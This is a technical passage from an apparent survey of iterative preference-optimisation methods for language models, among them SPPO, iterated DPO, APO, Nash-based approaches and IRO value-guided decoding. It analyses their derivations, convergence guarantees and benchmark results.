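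L_SPPO(θ) = E[ ( log( π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x) ) − η · ( P(y beats π_t) − 1/2 ) )² ]

The exact target for the log-ratio is η · P(y beats π_t) − log Z_t(x). SPPO replaces log Z_t(x) with η/2, so it doesn't have to estimate the sum. This approximation is reasonable for small η because a policy wins exactly half of its comparisons with itself. In the example, log Z_t(x) is 0.502 and η/2 is 0.5.

Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000 in their experiments, which makes the replacement much less accurate. In the example, log Z would be about 558 and η/2 would be 500. The loss would then have a target for C of e^60 times its starting probability, although that probability starts at 0.2 and can grow at most fivefold. Training on a real model stops long before it reaches such targets. SPPO's practical updates are therefore partial gradient steps toward the reweighted policy and do not reproduce it.

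Unlike DPO, SPPO gives each response its own target log-ratio. If one response always beats the other, SPPO's loss pushes the winner's log-ratio towards η/2 and the loser's towards −η/2. This discourages the drop in both probabilities that DPO's loss permits.

Large values of η also magnify the judge's mistakes. At η = 1,000, an error of 0.1 in a win probability moves the target log-ratio by 100. *S-SPPO*, a later variant, forces a tie between two answers that mean the same thing, because judges often confidently prefer one of them.

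### Why the policy can circle the equilibrium

Wu and colleagues' proof that SPPO approaches the Nash equilibrium applies to the average of the policies from all T rounds, not to the final policy alone. It assumes that the network matches each round's target exactly and that η shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Under these assumptions, the best possible opponent's advantage over the average policy also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

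The experiments use three rounds, which is too few for a useful guarantee. For the three-response example, the standard bound for this type of update allows the best opponent to win up to 102 per cent of comparisons after three rounds.

The last policy may never settle. Continuing the example with exact updates at η = 1 gives these probabilities:

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
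| 3 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| 42 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

While A is common, C has the highest win probability, so the updates make C more common. B then gains because it beats C, and A gains in turn because it beats B. The leader changes about every 13 rounds, and each new leader reaches a higher peak than the last. Each update favours the response most likely to beat the current policy, but the policy has changed by the time that response becomes common.

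The average of the policies from rounds 0 to 41 gives the three responses probabilities of 0.34, 0.34 and 0.31, close to the equilibrium. No response beats this average more than 51 per cent of the time, whereas C beats the policy at round 42 in 64 per cent of comparisons.

Using the average policy would mean storing the model from every round and picking one at random for each answer. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) object in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* to the storage and computation this requires. Developers normally release only the last model, so they need last-iterate convergence, meaning that the policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

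Larger steps make the circling much faster. At η = 40 with exact updates, C has more than 99.9 per cent of the probability after two rounds, and B has 95 per cent after three.

### Iterated DPO as a reweighting method

In each round, iterated DPO generates new responses, collects preferences between them and resets the reference policy to the current policy, π_t. DPO's implied reward is then measured against π_t, so the policy that best fits the round's comparisons is π_t reweighted using r_t, the reward function that best explains those comparisons, as the score. The training code runs gradient descent on the DPO loss without computing r_t or any weights, and a perfect fit would give the reweighted policy.

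When preferences form a cycle, no reward function fits them exactly, but DPO still fits the best one it can. If both responses in each pair come from π_t, the best-fitting rewards reproduce each response's overall win probability against π_t. A response with a higher win probability therefore gets a higher reward, so iterated DPO reweights by the probability of winning, much as SPPO does.

In the example, the fitted rewards are about 0.12, −0.36 and 0.24. Each is about four times the difference between the response's win probability and one half. When win probabilities are this close to one half, DPO with temperature β acts like SPPO with η = 4/β. The common setting β = 0.1 corresponds to η = 40, and exact iterated DPO would circle the equilibrium too.

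In a related argument, *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) shows that each round of iterated DPO implicitly minimises the KL divergence between the policy and a target policy derived from the judge's preferences.

In practice, training departs from the exact update in several ways. Developers often train on the best and worst of a few responses, which exaggerates the differences between them. Each pair usually has a single label, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and how much the policy changes depends on when training stops. Some versions also keep old pairs. The online DPO in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) adds each new comparison to a growing dataset, so the fitted rewards reflect win probabilities against a mixture of past policies.

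### Adding momentum

*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (He, Yuan and Gu, 2024) points out that iterated methods resemble the proximal-point method from optimisation theory, which solves a hard problem through a series of easier ones, each with a penalty for moving away from the previous solution. In iterated DPO, the penalty is the KL divergence from π_t.

Optimisers often speed up such methods with momentum, which continues part of the way in the direction of the last change. Accelerated Preference Optimization (APO) applies this idea between rounds. If π̂_t and π̂_{t+1} are the policies that training produced in two successive rounds, the next round starts from

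π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π̂_{t+1}(y|x) · ( π̂_{t+1}(y|x) / π̂_t(y|x) )^α

With α = 0.3, if a response's probability has doubled, the momentum step multiplies it by a further 1.23 before rescaling. The new policy generates the next responses and serves as the reference for training on them. After the final round, APO returns the trained policy without an extra momentum step.

Applying the formula to whole responses is impractical, so He, Yuan and Gu extrapolate the network's parameters instead. They add α times the last change in each parameter, which requires no data or training. This matches the formula only for policies whose scores are linear in their parameters.

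Their main theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent each exact update. With unlimited data, the gap in average reward between the last policy and the best one shrinks as (1−α)β/T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Iterated DPO is the case α = 0, so momentum multiplies the bound by 1−α. The bound still falls as 1/T, whereas in smooth convex optimisation momentum classically improves the rate from 1/T to 1/T².

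With a fixed reward and exact updates, momentum also has the same effect as a smaller β. After three rounds at α = 0.3, the policy is the starting policy multiplied by exp(3.69 · r/β), compared with exp(3 · r/β) for iterated DPO. Three rounds of iterated DPO with β reduced by 19 per cent would give the same policy.

The theorem has the same limitation when data is finite. A second term in the bound, for errors in estimating preferences, grows as 1/(1−α). Replacing β with (1−α)β in iterated DPO changes both terms exactly as momentum does. The bound therefore gives no reason to prefer momentum to a smaller β, although momentum may still help when training stops short of each round's target.

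He, Yuan and Gu prove that the last policy converges exponentially fast if the best response beats all others by a fixed margin in reward. They extend this result to SPPO's loss without assuming the Bradley-Terry model, but the extension requires a single response that does better than every alternative against every opponent. That condition rules out cycles, so the extension does not solve the problem of circling.

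### Experiments with SPPO and APO

Both projects trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback. The model generated its own responses, and PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, compared them. Wu and colleagues used about 60,000 prompts, split across the rounds. The table gives win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts. IPO is a pairwise method like DPO, but with a squared loss.

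| Model after three rounds | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| Iterated IPO (SPPO experiments) | 20.1% | 22.5% | 2,760 |
| Iterated DPO (SPPO experiments) | 22.3% | 23.4% | 2,189 |
| SPPO | 28.5% | 31.0% | 2,163 |
| Iterated DPO (APO experiments) | 30.0% | 37.6% | 2,736 |
| APO | 31.7% | 39.4% | 2,950 |

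In the SPPO experiments, iterated DPO's length-controlled win rate fell in the third round, while SPPO's rose in every round. SPPO led DPO by six points with answers of about the same length. It reached 38.8 per cent when starting from the stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

It is hard to credit SPPO's loss for this lead, because the gap between the two iterated DPO runs is even larger. Those runs used the same starting model, prompt source and judge, yet their final scores differ by almost eight points. The stronger DPO run also beat SPPO, though with much longer answers. Training settings therefore matter at least as much as the choice between the two losses.

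The results do not test the game formulation either. AlpacaEval measures wins against one fixed opponent, while a Nash equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any opponent. A policy could score well on the benchmark and still lose badly to a different opponent.

APO's advantage over iterated DPO was clearest early in training. After one round, the momentum step alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.4 to 28.2 per cent. After two rounds, APO reached 29.6 per cent and iterated DPO 26.9. APO's raw win rate after two rounds was 37.5 per cent, almost as high as iterated DPO's after three, and its answers were 100 characters shorter.

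The final lead of 1.8 points is too small to be conclusive. When He, Yuan and Gu varied α after the first round, the win rate was 25.3 per cent at 0.2, 28.2 at 0.3 and 24.4 at 0.4. A smooth effect of momentum would not produce such jumps, so much of the variation is probably noise. They did not test APO with SPPO's loss.

Both methods made answers longer from round to round. He, Yuan and Gu explain that PairRM tends to choose longer responses, and the effect accumulates as the model trains on its own output. Momentum strengthens the trend. The momentum step after the first round lengthened answers from 2,369 to 2,640 characters without any training.

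On MT-Bench, the average score fell from 7.64 before training to 7.43 with iterated DPO and 7.53 with APO. APO's score rose from 9.14 to 9.57 on the five categories closest to its training data, but this didn't make up for losses in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

### Making the last policy converge

A penalty for leaving a fixed reference policy, as in WIND, can stop the circling. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* does this with Nash-MD, in which the policy competes against a blend of itself and the initial policy. The final policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game rather than that of the original game. INPO, a later method, also trains with a KL penalty towards a fixed reference.

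The penalty moves the equilibrium towards the reference policy. Without it, the equilibrium probabilities are one third each. With the example's starting policy as the reference, they are 0.51, 0.27 and 0.22 at β = 1, and 0.41, 0.25 and 0.34 at β = 0.1. Whether this shift is a fault depends on the goal, since the penalty also protects against errors in the judge.

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) reaches the penalised equilibrium faster. Each update takes a trial step, then uses the preferences at the new point to take the real step from the original point. The error shrinks by a constant factor per update, without solving a separate training problem to completion in each round. However, each update requires two iterations, and the analysis covers only policies with a separate parameter for every response.

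Wang, Ma and colleagues instead remove the bias by updating the reference. Their method solves a game with a KL penalty, resets the reference to the resulting policy and repeats. They prove that if each game is solved exactly, each new policy is closer than the last to an equilibrium of the original game, unless the last was already an equilibrium. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference strongly enough to stop it circling, and the resets prevent the original reference from determining the final result.

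In practice, their method trains with policy gradients and resets the reference after a fixed number of iterations, without checking whether the policy has converged. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for three rounds on safety prompts and used GPT-4o to judge its answers against the supervised model's.

| Model | Wins | Losses | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 51.8% | 21.7% | 26.5% |
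| Round 2 | 69.9% | 10.8% | 19.3% |
| Round 3 | 79.5% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Same number of prompts, no self-play | 30.1% | 15.7% | 54.2% |

The version without self-play did much worse, and Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that a policy can overfit to a fixed opponent. Keeping the reference fixed also hurt performance. This may be partly because repeatedly resetting the reference lets the policy move further from its starting point, as a smaller β would. Gains in general abilities were small, with four rounds of training raising Llama-3-8B's average over six benchmarks from 33.2 to 34.0.

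Chen and colleagues drop the penalty and study optimistic multiplicative weights, an update based on a prediction of the opponent's next move. Where SPPO uses the current win probability P_t as the score, the optimistic version uses 2P_t − P_{t−1}, which is what the win probability will be next round if its latest change repeats. The correction reverses the spiral. Near the equilibrium of the cycle, with η = 1, SPPO's exact update moves the policy about 1.5 per cent further from it each round, while the optimistic update moves the policy about 1.6 per cent closer.

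Chen and colleagues use a table to compare how many steps different methods need before no opponent has an advantage larger than δ. They measure the advantage in the original game, without a penalty, and leave out constants and most logarithmic factors.

| Method | Steps | Policy that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 1/δ² | Average |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 1/δ² | Last |
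| EGPO | 1/δ | Last |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | log(1/δ) | Last |

The fast rate for the optimistic update requires a Nash equilibrium that gives every possible response some probability. The three-response cycle has such an equilibrium, but the set of all possible text responses does not, because a string of random characters loses to almost any sensible answer and no equilibrium would include it. Even when the condition holds, the rate depends on the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With 10^470 possible responses, that probability is at most 10^−470, and convergence would take far longer than any training run.

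Proofs that assume each response's probability can be adjusted separately also ignore that changing a network's parameters affects many responses at once. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses policies with shared parameters and proves that a simple self-play policy gradient, equivalent to an online version of IPO, converges in its last iterate with high probability. But the analysis also reveals a possible source of instability. The proposed remedy, Nash Prox, places the self-play updates inside a proximal-point method, so each stage penalises moving away from the policy it started from.

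## Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize: reweighting a frozen model during generation

Iterative Reweight-then-Optimize (IRO) leaves the language model's weights frozen and reweights its output during generation using value functions, which predict the final reward from an unfinished response. Each round trains one new value function by gradient descent and adds it to those from earlier rounds.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) called an early version of IRO "inference-time Successive Policy Iterations" in *Reinforcement Learning in Inference Time*. Zhang and colleagues' full paper on IRO considers users who can sample from a model but cannot change its weights, for example because a company offers it only through an API. These users cannot run PPO, DPO or weighted fine-tuning methods such as SPR.

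### The update for a single token

The reweighting update in earlier sections multiplies the probability of a whole response. IRO applies it to the next token. Let s be the prompt plus the tokens generated so far, and let V_t(s,a) be the average final reward if the next token is a and policy π_t generates the rest. For each s, a round looks for the token distribution π that maximises

E[ V_t(s,a) ] − β_t · KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_t(·|s) ), with a drawn from π

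This is the penalised objective from the background section, with tokens in place of responses and V_t in place of the reward. The solution has the same form:

π_{t+1}(a|s) = π_t(a|s) · exp( V_t(s,a)/β_t ) / Z_t(s)

Starting from the base model and substituting round by round gives

π_t(a|s) ∝ π_base(a|s) · exp( V_0(s,a)/β_0 + … + V_{t−1}(s,a)/β_{t−1} )

The normalising sums from earlier rounds cancel because each is the same for every token that could follow s. Generating text from the round t policy therefore requires only the frozen model and t value functions.

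V_t is calculated as if the old policy generates the rest of the response, but the new policy actually generates it. The estimate is good only if the two policies are similar, which is one reason for the KL penalty.

IRO's factor also differs from the exact one in the background section, which averages exp(r/β) over the possible completions. IRO averages the rewards before taking the exponential, which undervalues openings whose completions vary widely in reward.

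Suppose responses have two tokens, and the base model starts with A or B with equal probability. After B, the reward is always 2.5. After A, the second token earns either 4 or 0, again with equal probability. The best policy starts with A and then picks the token that earns 4. But the base model's average reward after A is only 2, so IRO's first round at β = 1 makes A less likely.

| Round | Probability of A, IRO's update | Probability of A, exact update on whole responses |
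|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The first round also makes the policy choose the better second token 98 per cent of the time, which raises the average reward after A to 3.93. The second round then makes A more likely than B. With a fixed reward, extra rounds of exact reweighting only act like a smaller β. But extra rounds of IRO can reverse an earlier mistake, because the values describe the current policy and change with it. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier value-guided methods for stopping after one round.

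### Training the value functions

In each round, the frozen model answers a new sample of prompts, guided by the value functions trained so far. In the first round there are none, so it generates without guidance. A reward model scores the finished responses, and gradient descent trains the new value function V to minimise

L(V) = E[ Σ_h ( V(s_h) − r(x,y) )² ]

where s_h is the prompt plus the first h − 1 tokens of the response. Every unfinished version of a response has the same target, the reward of the finished one. As in WIND's regression, the network learns an average, here the average reward of the responses that share an opening. The method therefore needs no human labels for intermediate steps. Long openings almost never repeat, however, so in practice the network has to generalise from similar ones.

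The first value function starts as a copy of the reward model, and each later one starts from the previous one. Zhang and colleagues train each for ten passes over its data.

### Searching in chunks

The exact update would need a value for every token in the vocabulary at every position, and a vocabulary can exceed 100,000 tokens. IRO instead uses beam search, which develops several partial responses, called beams, in parallel. K is the number of beams, B is the number of continuations per beam, and L is the number of tokens in a chunk of text.

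1. The base model generates K·B openings of L tokens each.
2. Each value function scores every opening. The program divides each score by that function's β and adds them up.
3. The program keeps the K openings with the highest totals.
4. The base model extends each of them with B new chunks, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the responses are complete.
5. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the program returns the best one.

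The main experiments use K = B = 4 and L = 16. The search always has 16 candidates, so it generates about as many tokens as best-of-16.

Several candidates are often identical, so copies of one opening could fill all four beams. A diversity rule prevents this by grouping identical candidates and taking the best from different groups first.

Beam search changes what β does. The candidates come from the base model, so their scores leave out its log-probability. The program keeps the K candidates with the highest scores. With one value function, dividing every score by β does not change the ranking, so β = 0.1 and β = 10 give the same result. With several value functions, only the ratios between their β values matter. The distance from the base model depends instead on K, B, L and the length of the response, and the procedure has no direct equivalent of the KL penalty.

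The method in *MAVIS* (2025) follows the formula more closely. It takes the base model's most likely next tokens, reweights their probabilities with value models and samples from the result. Each value model covers a separate objective, so a user can change the balance between objectives during generation.

The search also affects the training data, because IRO generates responses for later rounds with the same procedure, including step 5's selection of the best finished response. The later value functions therefore learn from selected responses, although the derivation requires ordinary samples from π_t. The first value function learns from unselected samples and stays in the total, which may limit the resulting bias.

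### A bound on the remaining error

Zhang and colleagues prove that IRO approaches the best policy under three main assumptions:

- The value network can represent the true value function of every round's policy.
- All values lie between 0 and a maximum r_max.
- The base model covers the best policy. For any sequence of tokens, the best policy's probability is at most C times the base model's.

Their theorem makes β_t grow in proportion to √(t+1). After T rounds with m responses each, it bounds the difference in average reward between the best possible policy and the best of IRO's rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ,

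gap ≤ 2·H·r_max · √( log T · log C / T ) + 2·H·r_max · √( C · log(T·|F|/δ) / m )

H is the maximum response length in tokens, and |F| is the number of functions the value network can choose from. The first term is the optimisation error, which would remain even with perfect value functions. Apart from a logarithm, it shrinks as 1/√T. The second term is the estimation error caused by learning values from a limited number of responses, and it shrinks as 1/√m. The proof in the appendix gives a second term at least 16 times as large.

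The first term comes from tracking the KL divergence from the best policy to the current one. When the current policy's reward is much lower than the best policy's, a reweighting step reduces this divergence in proportion to the reward gap divided by β_t. The step may also overshoot, which adds back at most r_max²/(2β_t²) per token position. The divergence starts at no more than H·log C and cannot fall below zero, so the average gap has to shrink. With β_t growing as √(t+1), the total overshoot grows only as about log T while the total step size grows as √T, which gives a rate of about log T/√T.

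The argument bounds an average over rounds, so it guarantees only that at least one round is good, and that round may not be the last.

With a constant β, the exact update would be a form of natural policy gradient and converge at a faster rate of 1/T. Zhang and colleagues use a growing β despite its slower rate because it gave steadier improvement in some of their experiments.

The argument for the second term has a gap. Round t's value function learns from responses from π_t, so its accuracy on the best policy's responses depends on how well π_t covers them. The proof uses the base model's coverage instead. In the two-token example, the first round cut the probability of the best opening from 0.50 to 0.38, so later policies can have worse coverage than the base model.

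Even without this gap, the bound gives little information about real language models. One of the experiments limits summaries to 53 tokens. Suppose r_max = 1 and the base model gives the best summary a probability of 10^−20, which is an average of 42 per cent per token over 53 tokens. C is then at least 10^20. After three rounds the first term is about 435, although the gap being bounded can never exceed 1. The first term falls below 1 only after about eight million rounds, each of which would add another value function. The second term contains C without a logarithm and exceeds ten billion for a dataset of 8,192 responses.

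### The claim of exponential savings

A second result compares IRO with best-of-N. Zhang and colleagues ask how many tokens each method must generate to have the same chance of finding the single best response. Their Proposition 1 gives the ratio

tokens for best-of-N / tokens for IRO = (B·K)^(H/L − 1)

With B·K = 16, H = 64 and L = 16, a response has four chunks. Let q be the probability that the base model generates the right chunk at any step. If q is small, 16 draws include the right chunk with probability about 16q, so IRO gets all four right with probability about (16q)⁴. Best-of-N needs all four right chunks in the same sampled response, which happens with probability about N·q⁴. These probabilities are equal when N = 16⁴ = 65,536. Best-of-N then generates 65,536 × 64 tokens and IRO generates 16 × 64, a ratio of 16³ = 4,096.

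IRO reduces calls to the scoring networks by a smaller factor, because it evaluates every value function after every chunk. With three value functions, IRO makes 192 calls and best-of-N makes 65,536, about 341 times as many.

The calculation treats all 16 candidates as attempts to continue the best response, which is correct for one beam with 16 successors. With K = B = 4, however, the 16 candidates continue four different openings, and only four candidates continue the right one. The chance of success is then at most 16q · (4q)³ = 1,024·q⁴. Best-of-N needs 1,024 responses to match it, so the saving falls from 4,096 to 4³ = 64.

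The proof also assumes that the base model picks tokens uniformly from its vocabulary. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, the correct 16-token chunk has a probability of about 10^−75. The proposition therefore compares the two methods' success probabilities when both are almost zero.

A trained model produces good chunks far more often, which shrinks IRO's advantage over best-of-N. Suppose half of all chunks at each step are good, and a response needs four good ones. Best-of-16 succeeds 64 per cent of the time, while IRO with perfect values almost always succeeds. To match IRO's success rate, best-of-N needs about 140 responses, which takes eight to nine times as many tokens as IRO.

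The proposition also makes the strong assumption that the weighted sum of the value functions matches the values of the best policy. In the two-token example, the first value function ranks the wrong opening higher, so a search that relied on it would discard the right one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a few rounds may not produce accurate enough values.

The larger experiment limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and the formula gives a ratio of about 10^153 for a response of that length. In that experiment, IRO's first round beat best-of-16 in about 55 per cent of comparisons.

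### Summarising Reddit posts

The smaller experiment used the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts. Zhang and colleagues started from Pythia models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters, both already trained on summarization with supervised learning. Value functions with 1 billion parameters guided both models, and a reward model of the same size scored the responses. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries of 300 test posts with summaries written by people.

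Zhang and colleagues also tested best-of-16, DPO, and two methods, ARGS and CARDS, that guide generation with an ordinary reward model. ARGS applies the reward model to unfinished text, but the model was trained only on complete responses, so they consider its scores unreliable. ARGS's summary of one post about overeating repeats the same few words until it reaches the length limit.

IRO had the highest win rate in both settings, and its win rate rose with each round. With the smaller base model, it beat DPO by 14 percentage points. With the larger one, it overtook DPO only in the third round, by 2 points. The standard error of a win rate near 50 per cent on 300 posts is about 3 points, so the 2-point difference could easily be chance.

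The comparison with DPO is also uneven because the DPO models generate one summary, while IRO develops 16 candidates in parallel and a reward model chooses the best finished one. Best-of-16 on the DPO model would use the same number of tokens, but Zhang and colleagues do not report it. They also used public DPO checkpoints instead of tuning DPO themselves. The 14-point lead therefore shows that a frozen model generating many candidates can beat a DPO model generating one.

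Someone who cannot change a model's weights cannot run DPO, so best-of-16 is their natural alternative.

Individual summaries give some idea of what changed between rounds. For the post about overeating, best-of-16 with the smaller model scored −0.36, while IRO scored −3.28 after one round, −1.10 after two and 1.64 after three. The first-round summary wasted much of its length by starting again from the beginning, but this problem was gone by the third round. Zhang and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate steady improvement, so the examples are not typical.

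One summary of the same post from the larger model ended in a long row of full stops but still scored 3.20, above the human summary's 3.08. Freezing the base model does not remove the risk of over-optimisation, because the search can exploit errors in the scores just as a trained policy can.

### AlpacaEval 2.0

The larger experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct as base models. The reward model and value functions were built from Mistral-7B, which belongs to a different model family and has its own vocabulary. The vocabularies don't need to match because the value functions score chunks of text instead of adjusting individual token probabilities. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4's answers.

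| Method | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.71% | 43.11% |
| ARGS | 30.62% | 43.02% |
| Best-of-16, implicit reward | 35.25% | 44.45% |
| Weak-to-strong search | 36.20% | 45.37% |
| Best-of-16, reward model | 39.61% | 47.45% |
| IRO, round 1 | 41.06% | 49.00% |
| IRO, round 2 | 42.20% | 49.75% |
| IRO, round 3 | 43.11% | 49.77% |

The IRO paper's abstract gives 43.80 per cent for the 8B model, but its results table gives 43.11. Zhang and colleagues' abstract for the workshop version also gives 43.80, so the number may have been carried over from that version.

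Most of the gain comes from generating 16 candidates and choosing the one the reward model scores highest. For the 8B model, this best-of-16 selection accounts for 8.9 of the 12.4 points between the base model and IRO's third round. The first value function adds 1.45 points, and the next two add 2.05 together. For the 70B model, best-of-16 accounts for 4.3 of 6.7 points, the first value function adds 1.55, and the next two add 0.77 together.

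The implicit reward in the table is the difference between the log-probabilities that a small DPO-trained model and the same model before DPO give to a response. Weak-to-strong search uses this reward to guide a search over chunks, much as IRO uses its value functions. Searching in chunks adds 0.95 points for the 8B model and 0.92 for the 70B model over best-of-16 with the same implicit reward. These gains are close to those from IRO's first round. IRO's larger lead over weak-to-strong search therefore comes mainly from a better reward, which also benefits best-of-16.

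With AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of somewhat under two points, which is larger than the improvement from one round to the next. Direct comparisons with best-of-16 give clearer evidence that guidance helps. For the 8B model, IRO's length-controlled win rate against best-of-16 was 55.4 per cent in the first round and 57.0 per cent in the third. For the 70B model, it rose from 53.4 to 55.6 per cent, with no gain after the second round. Each result comes from a single set of value functions, so the tests do not show how much results would vary between training runs.

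Longer answers do not explain the results, since the 8B model's raw win rate rose from 29.6 to 41.0 per cent, slightly less than its length-controlled rate did. However, GPT-4 was not a fully independent judge, because it also supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the dataset used to train the reward model. Part of the improvement may therefore come from matching GPT-4's preferences.

IRO's 43.11 per cent is not directly comparable with the 38.8 per cent that SPPO reached from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, because SPPO's model gives one answer per prompt, while IRO chooses from 16 candidates. The two methods may also have been judged against different reference answers. The paper describes IRO's only as GPT-4's, and the code published by Zhang and colleagues reads them from a file that the user supplies.

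Zhang and colleagues did not compare IRO with PPO on either task, or with DPO on AlpacaEval. They also left out a closely related method from *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance* (2024), which combines a value function with an implicit reward. That method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 19.51 to 26.51 per cent, and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct's from 25.58 to 33.75. Zhang and colleagues argue that a comparison would be unfair because the method's value function was trained on much more preference data, and that its implicit reward only works within one model family. They could have removed the difference in data by training both methods on the same set. The existing results come from different base models, so we cannot tell from them which method is better.

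### The effect of the search settings

Zhang and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the chunk length for the first value function. They measured length-controlled win rates against best-of-16 on 200 AlpacaEval prompts.

| Training responses | Chunks of 16 tokens | Chunks of 32 tokens | Chunks of 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 48.6% | 48.5% | 53.6% |
| 2,048 | 51.3% | 50.9% | 54.6% |
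| 4,096 | 56.5% | 49.0% | 53.5% |
| 8,192 | 59.9% | 58.0% | 56.2% |

With 1,024 training responses and short chunks, guidance did no better than best-of-16. A value function trained on little data predicts poorly from short text, so the search discards good candidates too early. With longer chunks, the value function scores more text at a time and has fewer chances to err. With 8,192 training responses, the shortest chunks had the highest win rate, although each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

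In a wider test of chunk lengths, from 4 to 512 tokens, performance rose and then fell as chunks got longer. As a chunk approaches the length of a whole response, the search can no longer intervene partway through and becomes best-of-16.

The diversity rule raised IRO's win rate against best-of-16 from 56 to 64 per cent, as judged by a reward model and counting ties as half. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the ranking with random selection, in which a chunk's chance of surviving is proportional to exp(value/temperature). This is much closer to the reweighting formula, because the base model generates the candidates and the exponential reweights them. The win rate was 63 per cent at a temperature of 0.5 but only 54.5 per cent at 0.7. Beam search therefore has no clear advantage over sampling from the reweighted distribution, except that it does not need a carefully chosen temperature.

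With the first β fixed at 1, the best β for the second value function was 1 for summaries and about 2 on AlpacaEval. The summary test included no values below 1, so a smaller value might have worked better. In the main AlpacaEval experiment, the three value functions had β values of 1, 2 and 2.5. This gives them weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.4 in the total score, so the earliest and least refined predictions count most.

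Using more candidates improved results overall, in tests with up to about 36. With many candidates, the value function from the first round performed worse than expected, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to limited training data. A wider search is more likely to find text that the value function scores too highly. Value functions from later rounds corrected much of this problem, and IRO stayed well above best-of-N, whose results levelled off early.

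### The cost of guidance

IRO and best-of-16 generate the same number of tokens, but IRO does more computation per token. In the 8B experiment, IRO processes the candidates with the base model, three value functions and the reward model, which total 36 billion parameters. Best-of-16 uses only the base model and reward model, which total 15 billion. By this rough count, IRO needs 2.4 times as much computation. For the 70B model the ratio is only about 1.3, because the base model accounts for most of the computation. The difference in running time may be smaller, since networks process existing text faster than they generate new text.

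A fairer, equal-compute comparison for the 8B model would therefore compare IRO with about best-of-38. Best-of-N levels off early, which suggests that the extra candidates would not close the gap completely.

At 16-bit precision, the networks in the 8B experiment take up about 72 GB, compared with 16 GB for the base model alone. Every further round adds 14 GB. Zhang and colleagues find that two or three rounds are usually enough. A model trained with DPO, SPPO or weighted fine-tuning takes up no more memory than before and needs to generate only one answer.

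IRO saves much memory during training only if the value function is much smaller than the base model. At the 18 bytes per parameter estimated earlier for weighted fine-tuning, training a 7B value function takes about 126 GB. Training the 8B base model would take 144 GB, so the saving is small, while training the 70B model would take 1,260 GB, ten times as much as the value function.

For a model behind an API, the provider must also let users continue a partial response. Generating a 2,048-token answer in 16-token chunks takes 128 successive stages, and between stages the user's program has to score the candidates and send the four best back to the model.

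## How reweighting relates to gradient steps, and what is proved

The methods in the previous sections use different scores and training losses, but most compute or approximate the same update. The table also includes PPO and DPO for comparison.

| Method | Score | Weight or target | What gradient descent trains | New responses each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Reward | Larger for better-scoring text | Policy | Yes, plus existing data |
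| VAR | Reward | exp(reward/β) divided by an estimate of Z | Policy | No |
| DAR | Reward minus the prompt's average | Capped exp(advantage/β), discounted for leaving π_ref | Policy | Yes |
| RAFT | Rank among K responses | 1 for the best response, 0 for the rest | Policy | Yes |
| J-BOND | Rank against two anchor responses | Best-of-N distribution | Policy | Yes |
| WIND | Win, tie or loss against one response | Target for each response's raw score | Policy | Yes |
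| SPPO | Share of wins against a group | Target for each response's log-ratio | Policy | Yes |
| Iterated DPO | Preference between two responses | Never computed, but implied by a perfect fit | Policy | Yes |
| IRO | Predicted final reward | Sum of value/β, used to rank chunks of text | Value function only | Yes |
| PPO | Advantage of each token | None | Policy and value function | Yes |
| DPO | Preference between two responses | Never computed, but implied by a perfect fit | Policy | No |

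Most proofs about these methods concern an idealised policy with a separate parameter for every response. For such a policy, reweighting is a kind of gradient step.

### Ordinary and natural gradient steps

A softmax policy gives each response y a parameter θ_y, called a logit, and makes its probability proportional to exp(θ_y). Adding c to a logit multiplies the response's probability by exp(c), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. Every gradient step on the logits therefore reweights the responses, and gradient methods differ only in the factors they use.

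Raising θ_y slightly makes y more likely and takes probability from the other responses in proportion to their size. The effect on the average reward is

∂E[r]/∂θ_y = π(y) · A(y), where A(y) = r(y) − E[r]

An ordinary gradient step of size η adds η · π(y) · A(y) to the logit of each response y. Because the change is proportional to the current probability π(y), the logit of a rare response changes slowly, however good the response is.

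Natural policy gradient removes this factor. It measures a step by how far the output distribution moves, not by how far the parameters move. If a small step adds v(y) to each logit, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is about half the variance of v under π. The natural gradient is the v that satisfies

π(y) · ( v(y) − E[v] ) = π(y) · A(y)

The left side is v multiplied by the Fisher information matrix, which encodes this measure of distance, and the right side is the ordinary gradient. The factor π(y) cancels. The advantages average zero, so v = A is a solution, and a step of size η gives

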